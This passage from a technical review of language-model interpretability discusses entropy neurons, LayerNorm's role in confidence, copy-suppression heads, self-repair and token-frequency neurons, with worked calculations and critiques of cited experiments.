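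They also checked whether the neurons change confidence without changing the answer. In LLaMA2 7B, they ablated last-layer neurons on 4,000 tokens and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the top-ranked token changed. Ablating one group of neurons, whose effect came mainly through the normalisation, altered the entropy but rarely the top token, as expected if these neurons scale all the logits together.

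The divisor accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The samples for the larger models were small, but sample size is unlikely to explain the gap, because LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B were each tested on 30 sequences and gave very different results. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are responsible, but they didn't investigate these in detail.

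### When most of the effect takes another route

In Pythia and Gemma, more than half of the effect remains with the normalisation divisor held fixed. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that these neurons write mostly into the null space, which Stolfo and colleagues defined as the bottom 1% of directions.

One reason is that a neuron's output can lie mostly in the null space and still have a substantial component outside it. At $\rho = 0.9$, that component is 44% as long as the whole output vector, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. The unembedding stretches this component far more than the rest, so even a fairly small one can have a large direct effect. The singular values for the bottom 1% of directions may also be further from zero in these models than in GPT-2 Small, because a fixed percentage selects the smallest values whether or not they are tiny.

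The direct route can also change confidence, because a neuron that lowers the logits of the leading tokens raises entropy without acting through the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues ran a parallel test for token frequency neurons. After ablating a neuron, they restored the part of the logits that lies along the tokens' log frequencies to its original value, instead of freezing the divisor. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, this direction accounted for around 60% of some neurons' effect. Others had negative scores, so their effects through the two routes opposed each other. A neuron in Pythia could therefore affect entropy mainly through the logits of common and rare tokens.

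The figures for Pythia and Gemma may also understate the divisor's role, because the test measures loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. A small direct change to that token's logit affects the loss but may hardly affect the entropy. The divisor could therefore account for 35% of a neuron's effect on loss but considerably more of its effect on entropy. Repeating the test with entropy as the outcome would check this.

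Later papers tend to omit these differences when they describe the neurons. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes entropy neurons as a class that changes the LayerNorm scale through the null space and serves "a calibration function". The part about the scale describes the neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2 well. For Pythia and Gemma, it would be more accurate to say that the neurons change confidence partly through the final normalisation. The low-norm neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected in Llama-3-8B also need this test.

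### Taking LayerNorm out of the model

The divisor can also be frozen permanently. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in every LayerNorm of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models with a constant, its average over a batch of text. Replacing every divisor at once wrecks the model, so they replaced one at a time, leaving the final normalisation until last, and trained the model a little after each replacement. GPT-2 Small needed 300 training steps and GPT-2 Medium 500.

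The models still worked. On a filtered sample of the Pile, a large text collection, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. The comparison models included the originals and controls that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues picked the three strongest entropy neurons in the last layer, numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144. Neuron 945 is not among them because Gurnee and colleagues used a replication of GPT-2 with different random seeds. Baroni and colleagues ablated each neuron on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. This changed the loss noticeably in the original model, most of all for neuron 3144. The loss changed less in the control and not at all in the model without LayerNorm.

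This confirms the path for these neurons, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because a vector in the null space can't affect the logits if the divisor is constant. Only the neurons' direct route could have produced an effect, so the experiment shows that this route is negligible. The mediation test had shown much the same for similar neurons in GPT-2 Small. Neither experiment shows that the original model adjusts these neurons to suit the text.

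In the model without LayerNorm, the three neurons could no longer do anything, yet they kept their large weights and low LogitVar, and the null space survived almost unchanged. For the argument from weight decay, this means that large weights don't prove a neuron is useful now. But weight decay had only 500 steps to shrink the weights, so the result doesn't show whether useless neurons would keep large weights through a full training run.

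### How much of the model's confidence do they control?

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues print the original model's error as 0.0019, but their confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019. The error therefore nearly doubled, whereas the printed figure would imply an 18-fold increase.

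The loss of the entropy neurons' effect probably explains only part of the fall in entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. Ablating all three neurons together in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers entropy by about 0.09 (slightly more than 3%), which is about a quarter of that fall. Other entropy neurons might add something, but Baroni and colleagues think that the overconfidence has further causes. GPT-2 Medium has 49 normalisation steps, and entropy neurons in the last layer depend on just one of them. Without the other 48, every attention head and feed-forward block receives inputs whose size varies more than before, which could easily damage the model's handling of uncertainty.

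The 3% is still informative because the loss changed by only 0.1% in the same experiment. This contrast fits the claim that these neurons alter the spread of the prediction much more than its accuracy. However, much of the contrast would be expected if the neurons help on some tokens and hurt on others, since the improvements and harms cancel in the average loss.

Two features of the removal procedure make the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. First, it involves extra training, which can change a model's confidence by itself. In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 in the model without LayerNorm, so the extra training lowered entropy, and the model without LayerNorm was less confident than its control. Second, to stabilise the removal, Baroni and colleagues added a training loss that penalised differences in the final divisor between positions.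 Entropy neurons supposedly work by producing such differences, so the loss penalised their effect while the final normalisation was still in place. A cleaner test would replace only the final normalisation and use a control trained with the same additional loss.

The results for GPT-2 Small were more favourable to the claim about entropy neurons. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control model brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, so their predictions differed, and the equal entropies could be partly a coincidence.

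GPT-2 XL was an exception in another way. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three neurons caused "confidence to increase rather than decrease". They seem to have meant entropy, because in the smaller models the ablation lowered entropy and so increased confidence. If entropy did rise, the formula for the squared length may explain why. A search based on weight norm and LogitVar doesn't take into account whether a neuron usually lengthens or shortens the residual vector, so it can select neurons like 2882 as readily as neurons like 945.

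### The error from ignoring the normalisation

Freezing the divisor is also a common shortcut. Direct logit attribution estimates what a component contributes to each logit by multiplying its output by the unembedding, using the divisor from the unaltered run. Baroni and colleagues measured the error in this estimate for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared the estimate for the correct token's logit with the actual change when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the actual change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm, because its divisor is constant.

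The two groups use "direct effect" differently. Baroni and colleagues use it for the change when the normalisation is recomputed, because no later layer intervenes. Stolfo and colleagues would call this a total effect, and they reserve "direct" for the change that remains when the divisor is frozen.

An error of 49% seems to conflict with the finding that freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but differences between the experiments could explain this. An attention head writes a much larger vector than a typical neuron does, and removing its output completely is a bigger change than setting a neuron to its mean. The experiments also measured different outcomes, the correct token's logit in one and the loss in the other. A new divisor rescales every logit, which can change the correct token's logit a lot while barely changing its probability, and the loss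 depends only on that probability. So the 49% doesn't apply to individual neurons, but it does show that entropy neurons aren't the only components that act through the final normalisation. They differ from the others in having little effect by any other route.

### Why is there a null space at all?

If training had produced the null space so that entropy neurons could use it, that would support the idea of dedicated confidence circuitry, but there are at least two other explanations for the null space.

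Stolfo and colleagues propose that dropout during training produces the unembedding's null space. They reason that a model trained with dropout does better if it stores the same information in several places, which would make some directions of the unembedding nearly superfluous. When they compared Pythia 160M with and without dropout, about ten of the smallest singular values differed the most, a number close to the 12 null directions in GPT-2 Small. They note that entropy neurons may also exist in models trained without dropout. Running the mediation test on both versions of Pythia 160M would show whether the version with the larger null space also has stronger entropy neurons.

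A different explanation comes from attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Many heads then attend to the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) linked these sinks to the null space in LLaMA2 models. Cancedda studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which he called "dark". In LLaMA2 7B, there are about 205 of these directions, including the 40 that Stolfo and colleagues used.

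Cancedda found that the feed-forward block in layer 3 of LLaMA2 13B writes a huge vector at the first token, almost entirely in dark directions. Cancedda had expected these directions to carry long-range information about the text. The vector stays there until the last few layers replace it with a prediction. A large vector at that position helps attention heads find the sink, and keeping it in dark directions presumably limits how much it interferes with next-token prediction.

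Cancedda tested this by deleting the dark component of every token's residual vector after an early layer, which sharply increased the loss. Cancedda then replaced each dark component with the one at the same position in a different text. This changed every position except the first, because the first token is the same in every text. The sharp increase in loss disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda deleted the dark component at the first token only. Cancedda concluded that the primary function of the dark directions is to support attention sinks.

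This doesn't rule out entropy neurons. If the swap is made before the last layer, that layer's neurons can still write to the null space afterwards. A component swapped in from ordinary text also probably has a fairly normal length, so the divisor may change little. The loss is an insensitive measure here too, since ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed it by only 0.1%. Both accounts can be true if training created the null space for attention sinks, or as a side effect of dropout, and last-layer neurons then came to use it at other positions.

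A last-layer neuron that helps to erase the sink vector would have large weights, a high $\rho$ and a strong effect through the divisor, even if it did not regulate confidence in ordinary text. In the GPT-2 Medium models that kept LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's residual vector was close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. A few such positions could distort an average, so an experimenter should leave out the first position or report it separately before concluding that a neuron changes confidence elsewhere.

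## Testing whether a neuron suppresses tokens

A suppression neuron's output weights show which logits it lowers. Determining when the neuron activates and whether this improves the prediction is harder. The suppression neurons Gurnee and colleagues studied activate far more often just before the tokens they suppress, which is puzzling because suppression would seem to hurt the prediction most there.

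### Trimming a plausible guess

Base rates explain much of the puzzle. Suppose that a text has 1,000 positions, that a year is plausible at 50 of them, and that a year follows at 10 of those 50. Two more years appear elsewhere. A neuron that activates at exactly the 50 plausible positions is active before 10 of the 12 years (83%), but before only 40 of the 988 other tokens (4%). But a year follows only a fifth of its activations. If the rest of the model gives years a much higher probability than that, lowering their probability improves the prediction. This example is one way to make Gurnee and colleagues' "plausible but not certain" interpretation concrete.

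How much the neuron helps depends on how wrong the guess was. Suppose that without the neuron, years hold 30% of the probability between them, and that the neuron lowers every year's logit by 1. Each year's weight in the softmax shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so the years' share becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.37}{0.3 \times 0.37 + 0.7} \approx 13.6\%$$

The neuron raises the loss by 0.79 if the next token is a year and lowers it by 0.21 otherwise. If the true rate of years is $q$, the average change in loss is $q - 0.21$, so the neuron helps only when the true rate is below about 21%. It raises the average loss by 0.09 at a true rate of 30% and lowers it by 0.07 at 13.6%.

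For a set of tokens with total probability $P$ and a neuron that lowers their logits by $s$, the average change in loss is

$$qs + \ln\left(1 - P + Pe^{-s}\right)$$

A neuron with a weaker effect can help even when the error is smaller. If it lowered the year logits by only 0.1, it would help whenever the true rate was below about 29%.

### "Suppresses years" or "corrects overconfidence about years"?

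In the example, the neuron suppresses years whatever their true rate is, but it corrects overconfidence only if the model had overestimated the probability of years. "Suppresses years" and "corrects overconfidence about years" are therefore different claims, and the activation pattern that Gurnee and colleagues report fits both.

If the model predicts too many years after the neuron is removed, that would not establish the second label, because training adjusts all the neurons together. If some neurons add 2 to the year logits and a suppression neuron subtracts 1, the complete model may be well calibrated, and removing the suppression neuron will make it overconfident. This would happen even if the neuron subtracted the same amount at every plausible position and so carried no information about when the model was wrong.

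A better test is whether the neuron's activation tracks the model's errors. An experimenter could set the neuron to its mean, collect positions where the model then assigns years a probability of about 30%, and split them by the neuron's original activation. If years follow 30% of the time in both halves, the neuron suppresses years without detecting overconfidence. If they follow 40% of the time where the activation was low and 20% where it was high, the neuron's activation contains information about the error, and its variation moves the prediction in the right direction. With 1,000 positions in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the test needs a large sample of text but no unusual methods.

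The same calculation shows that suppressing tokens can either raise or lower the model's confidence. When the neuron cuts the years' share from 30% to 13.6%, the model becomes more certain that the next token isn't a year. If the share had started at 90%, the neuron would have cut it to 77% and made the model less certain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that late suppression neurons leave the distribution "sharpened or made more calibrated", and a single neuron could do either, depending on the text.

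### Many neurons for the same tokens

The ensemble hypothesis, from Gurnee and colleagues, is that a model pools its many year neurons into one estimate. It assumes that each neuron's estimate has some independent error, so an individual neuron may often be wrong even when the group is right.

The benefit depends on the word "independent". Averaging $n$ estimates whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$ leaves an error variance of

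$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the variance to a tenth, but if the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, it only falls to 55%. Some correlation is very likely because all the year neurons in a layer read the same residual stream. Recording their activations at plausible positions and measuring how far their errors agree would show how much the model could gain from averaging.

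Gurnee and colleagues mention other reasons why a model might have near-duplicate neurons in general. Weight decay may favour spreading a computation across several neurons, or the neurons may share common triggers but differ on rare ones. They found very few neurons with duplicate weights, which they take as support for ensembles and for differing rare triggers. The year neurons might also be active in different contexts, such as one in citations and another in biographies. In that case they should mostly be active at different positions, whereas neurons in an ensemble should be active at the same positions.

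Published case studies tend to leave this question open because they pick the clearest neurons. For example, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) presents six prediction and suppression neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, most chosen because they had the highest kurtosis in their class.

### The fullest worked case: a copy suppression head

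The most thorough test of a suppression claim was done on an attention head rather than a neuron. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. A neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector, but an attention head can suppress a different token each time because it copies information from whichever earlier position it attends to.

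In their account, earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. The head then attends to that earlier appearance and writes a vector that lowers the token's logit. Given "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict another "love", and the head lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This label is much easier to test than "suppresses years" because it states when the head acts as well as what it does.

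McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of completions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if the repeated token was among the model's top 10 predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the 10 tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three conditions.

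They also tested the account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the 10 tokens the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend most strongly to it. The match between the prediction and the attended token was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the token's input vector. This counts against the explanation that the head only matches similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens.

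The most informative experiment removes everything except the claimed behaviour. At each position, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each kept token, they retained only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The share of the head's effect explained is

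$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% in the hundredth of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

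This is much stronger evidence than a list of striking examples, because anything else the head did on ordinary text would have lowered the score. But the experiment used the head's own attention weights for the tokens it kept, so it shows what the head does with a token it attends to, and only partly tests whether the account predicts how strongly the head attends. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when, or how much, the head suppresses. A stricter version of the experiment, which also restricted what the head could read from the model's current prediction, recovered less of the effect.

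### Copy suppression or calibration?

The difficulty with the years example also arises for L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that has been studied more. L10H7 increases entropy, while most heads in the model decrease it, and it reduces the model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues consider calling it a calibration head, but point out that better calibration may be incidental if the head formed to undo naive copying by earlier layers.

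They suggest studying how the head develops during training to separate the possibilities. If it formed to reduce overconfidence, it should first help where the model is nearly certain, because extra confidence there lowers the loss only slightly when the model is right and raises it a lot when the model is wrong. If it formed to suppress naive copying, it should develop along with the copying. A third theory is that GPT-2 needs such heads because it uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, which makes it too inclined to repeat the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

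Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced suppressing heads through the training of Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". For a period early in training, all three models ranked the repeated name, "John", above the correct one. Pythia 160M did worst after 2,000 training steps, when it ranked the correct name higher in only 31.7% of cases, although its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout.

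Dahiya and Blondin found that a group of heads was already copying the repeated name at this point. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, head L8H9 counteracts the error the most and places 93% of its attention on the second "John". At the low point, it placed less than 1% of its attention there and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. A thousand steps later, it placed 85% of its attention there, and the model had begun to recover.

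They then copied only the mature head's weights into the early model. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences in Pythia 160M, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Removing the head from the mature 160M model weakened the preference, but the model still chose correctly 78% of the time, so other components also contribute.

The order of events fits the naive-copying theory. The results also give some evidence against the overconfidence theory, because at the low point Pythia 160M gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%. However, the model may have made many more confident errors on ordinary training text, where the head learned, than on these sentences. Dahiya and Blondin chose the suppressing heads by how much they help in the trained model, and the test doesn't show that these heads respond to the model's own prediction, as L10H7 does.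 Dahiya and Blondin also leave open whether copying makes suppression useful or the training data leads models to learn copying first.

### Self-repair

If a suppressing component responds to a prediction, removing the source of the prediction also reduces the suppression. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both changes, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which understates the head's direct effect. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

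McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. Later attention layers sometimes took over the ablated layer's function. Late feed-forward blocks normally lowered the logit of the model's top token, but lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was ablated. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can't be only an adaptation to dropout.

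Copy suppression accounts for part of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where later heads compensate for ablated ones. On the same kind of sentence about names, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three heads that mainly copy the correct name to the output. L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the compensation, because the name was less strongly predicted and they suppressed it less. Suppressing heads can also replace each other. If L10H7 is ablated, the token it would have suppressed remains strongly predicted, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

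Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change expected from losing the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

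Part of this compensation needs no response from any later component. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the correct logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor ratio is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the loss.

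Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They measured this on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and capped each token's share between 0 and 100%. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate. They also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, but the two quantities would be the same only if repair were complete.

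Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining repair to neurons in the last feed-forward block. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top 10 compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be suppression neurons, each suppressing its own set of tokens. If so, this is good evidence that suppression neurons respond to the model's current guess. An experimenter could test this on neurons that suppress years by ablating the components that promote years and checking whether those neurons become less active.

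For a neuron in the last layer, only the normalisation can produce self-repair. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which distorts the length of the residual vector most. Neither method stops later components from responding when a neuron in an earlier layer is ablated, so any ablation result should be reported alongside the neuron's direct effect in the unaltered run.

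Layers also partly cancel each other's output without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the vectors are equally long, each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2, so it is probably separate from the late suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2.

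Late suppression can also be hard to attribute to a single component. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested a conjecture that feed-forward blocks in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the correct answer. If so, replacing each block's output with its output from another run should have shown a large negative effect in at least one layer. No block had a large enough effect, and the most influential blocks in the middle-to-late layers favoured the correct answer. This ruled out a single responsible block, but several blocks could still suppress the answer together.

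### Suppressing common tokens

Token frequency neurons can suppress tokens across the whole vocabulary according to how common they are. Stolfo and colleagues defined a direction in logit space, $\mathbf{v}$, whose entry for each token is the log of the token's frequency minus the average log frequency over all tokens. A neuron that moves the logits along $\mathbf{v}$ raises common tokens and lowers rare ones, and a neuron that moves them in the opposite direction does the reverse. If "the" is 10,000 times as common as some rare word, their log frequencies differ by 9.2, so a neuron that subtracts a tenth of each token's log frequency from its logit would lower the logit of "the" by 0.92 relative to that of the rare word.

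Their mediation test for these neurons restores the logits along $\mathbf{v}$ after mean ablation:

$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{\ell}} = \boldsymbol{\ell}' + \frac{(\boldsymbol{\ell} - \boldsymbol{\ell}')\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ and $\boldsymbol{\ell}'$ are the logits before and after ablation. If the change in loss mostly disappears, the neuron acted mainly by favouring common or rare tokens. In Pythia 410M, restoring this direction substantially reduced the effect of five selected neurons in the last layer.

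These neurons might regulate confidence because token frequencies are a sensible guess when the text gives little guidance. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less certain Pythia 410M is, the closer its prediction tends to be to the token frequency distribution. Neuron 23.417, in the last layer, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, even though higher activation raises entropy and brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies. This is surprising because one would expect a neuron that lowers confidence to promote common tokens.

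Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is biased, on average, towards predicting common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) gives some indirect support for a push towards common tokens. It examined outlier dimensions, a few entries of the residual stream with unusual values, and found that models predict frequent tokens less often when these dimensions are ablated. Neuron 23.417 might offset such a push, but the ablation doesn't show that the intact model predicts common tokens too often.

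The sign could also arise without any average bias. A model that gives "the" 90% at a few positions and almost nothing elsewhere may still predict it as often as it occurs. But at those few positions, lowering the probability of common tokens flattens the prediction and moves it towards the frequency distribution. Stolfo and colleagues illustrated the neuron's effect on tokens that the model had correctly ranked first, which probably include many common ones. Comparing the model's average probability for each token over a large sample with the token's frequency would show whether there is a bias.

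A toy vocabulary shows how much depends on the top token. Suppose that three tokens have frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, and that a neuron subtracts half of each log frequency from the logits:

| Top token | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common | 90%, 7%, 3% | 81%, 12%, 7% | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| The rarest | 7%, 3%, 90% | 3%, 2%, 95% | 0.39 to 0.23 |

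Suppressing common tokens lowers the model's confidence when its top token is common and raises it when its top token is rare. This may explain why neuron 23.417 made the model more confident on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages, the neuron became more active, and undoing the increase raised entropy. On repeated text, a model can be nearly certain of a rare word because it has just seen it, and suppressing common tokens shifts more probability to that word. Splitting the results of both experiments by the frequency of the top token would test this. If this explanation holds, the neuron suppresses common tokens in both settings but lowers confidence in only one.

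A neuron can affect rare tokens even if its effects don't track token frequency across the vocabulary. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found that, during training, a small group of neurons develops a large influence on the loss for rare English words. Some of these neurons boost those words, and others suppress them. A boosting neuron might have the same role as neuron 23.417, or it might promote a few unrelated words that happen to be rare. The test along $\mathbf{v}$ could distinguish these cases.

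### A neuron or a direction?

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that token frequency neurons are surface signs of something simpler. They looked for one direction in the residual stream that the unembedding turns into the log frequencies of tokens, and found a good fit in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. Fitting it takes one least-squares calculation on the weights and a count of tokens in a corpus. The model's prediction then has the form

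$$p(t \mid \text{text}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(t)^{\lambda}\, L(t)$$

where $L$ is the contribution from the rest of the residual vector and $\lambda$ measures how much the model relies on token frequency. At $\lambda = 0$ this reliance disappears, and a negative value suppresses common tokens.

In Llama models processing 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the models received more information. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and rose sharply again where they switched to a different article. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, so suppressing common tokens is not limited to one neuron in a small model. Artificially lowering $\lambda$ improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and raising it made them worse.

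These experiments link the frequency direction to context more clearly than Stolfo and colleagues could link any one frequency neuron. The neurons could still have a role, because something has to reduce $\lambda$ as the text becomes more informative, and neurons such as 23.417 are candidates.

The two groups also measure a neuron's contribution differently. Stolfo and colleagues project its logit effects onto $\mathbf{v}$, which is equivalent to comparing its output vector with $\mathbf{W}_U^T\mathbf{v}$. The other group uses the least-squares direction, $(\mathbf{W}_U^T\mathbf{W}_U)^{-1}\mathbf{W}_U^T\mathbf{v}$. These directions are the same only in special cases, such as when the unembedding stretches every direction equally, so a neuron could lower common tokens by one measure and increase $\lambda$ by the other. Computing both measures for neuron 23.417 would show whether its unexpected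 sign depends on which one is used.

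## Checking that the model uses entropy neurons on ordinary text

The mediation test shows how an entropy neuron affects a prediction, but the size of the effect depends on the neuron's activation. When Gurnee and colleagues set neuron 945's activation to large values, entropy rose. They acknowledge that this shows only what the neuron could do.

Forcing a neuron to a large activation can greatly exaggerate its effect on ordinary text. Suppose a residual vector has length 10, and a neuron with weight norm 1 writes at right angles to it. An activation of 20 lengthens the vector to 22.4, while an activation of 2 lengthens it only to 10.2. Making the activation ten times smaller therefore makes the added length about 60 times smaller. If the neuron's activation never rises much above 2 on real text, the neuron has almost no influence on the model's predictions.

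### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation starts from the activations that real text produces, but the result still depends on the value that replaces them. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on most text and 9 on repeated passages. If those passages make up a tenth of the corpus, its mean activation is 1.8.

| Intervention | Activation on most text | Activation on repeated text |
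|---|---|---|
| Fix at 30 | 1 → 30 | 9 → 30 |
| Replace with the overall mean | 1 → 1.8 | 9 → 1.8 |
| Replace with the mean on repeated text | 1 → 9 | 9 → 9 |
| Clip at the overall mean | unchanged | 9 → 1.8 |

Mean ablation removes the neuron's response to repetition, but it also raises the activation slightly everywhere else. Clipping avoids this side effect, so it is better for testing what the neuron does when it is unusually active, but it can't show what happens when the activation falls below the mean. The reference data also matter because, as the third row shows, an experimenter who took the mean from repeated text and then tested on repeated text would find no effect.

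Mean ablation can lower average entropy even though it leaves the average activation unchanged. To a good approximation for small changes, the average change in entropy is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(s, n) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[c\,(n-\bar{n})^2\right]$$

where $n$ is the activation, $s$ is the entropy added per unit of activation at that position, and $c$ is the rate at which $s$ itself grows. The first term is negative if the neuron is most active where it has the most effect, which would be a sign of use. The second can be negative even if the activation varies at random, because doubling a small activation more than doubles the extra length. Shuffling a neuron's activations between positions would separate the two, since it removes the covariance and keeps the spread.

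### Repeated text

The most detailed study of natural activations is Stolfo and colleagues' study of induction, in which a model continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Attention heads called induction heads do this by attending to the token that followed and raising its logit.

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 inputs (500, according to their appendix), each made by repeating a 100-token sequence from C4. Loss and entropy both fell sharply on the second pass, as one would expect if the model used the repetition to predict tokens. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The changes in entropy neurons were also among the largest in the last layer, both in GPT-2 Small and in LLaMA2 7B.

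They then clipped each neuron's activation on the second pass to its mean from the first. That mean is a sensible reference because both passes contain the same tokens, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain the result. Position could explain some of it, since the second pass always comes later. Running the same clipping on 200 tokens without a repeat would show whether it does.

Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 70%. In a choice between two tokens, a 70% reduction would raise the likelier token's probability from 80% to about 96.5%. This is a large effect for one neuron, but 70% is the maximum, and the reduction was smaller at most positions.

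The other neurons had much weaker effects, and some worked in the opposite direction. Clipping 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, so their extra activity had been making the model more confident. This could happen if they write in the direction opposite to the existing null-space component and so shorten the residual vector. The paper's summary that entropy neurons raise entropy on repeated text therefore rests largely on the result for 11.2378. Token frequency neurons don't always make the model less confident either. In Pythia 410M, clipping neurons 3412 and 87 raised entropy on repeated text, as clipping 23.417 did, well above the level for ten random neurons.

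Stolfo and colleagues checked that the effect wasn't limited to artificial inputs by finding 1,000 passages in C4 in which a six-token sequence occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it reduced entropy by at most 20%. This result is a better guide to ordinary text than the one from artificial inputs. The smaller effect is reasonable, because a six-token repeat is much weaker evidence of copying than a 100-token one.

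Unlike the others, neuron 11.2870 was strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat, where it raised entropy. Stolfo and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has another "Mr.", where a different name could easily follow. If the neuron responds to cases like this, "raises entropy at the start of a repeat" describes it better than "regulates confidence".

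### What makes the neuron activate?

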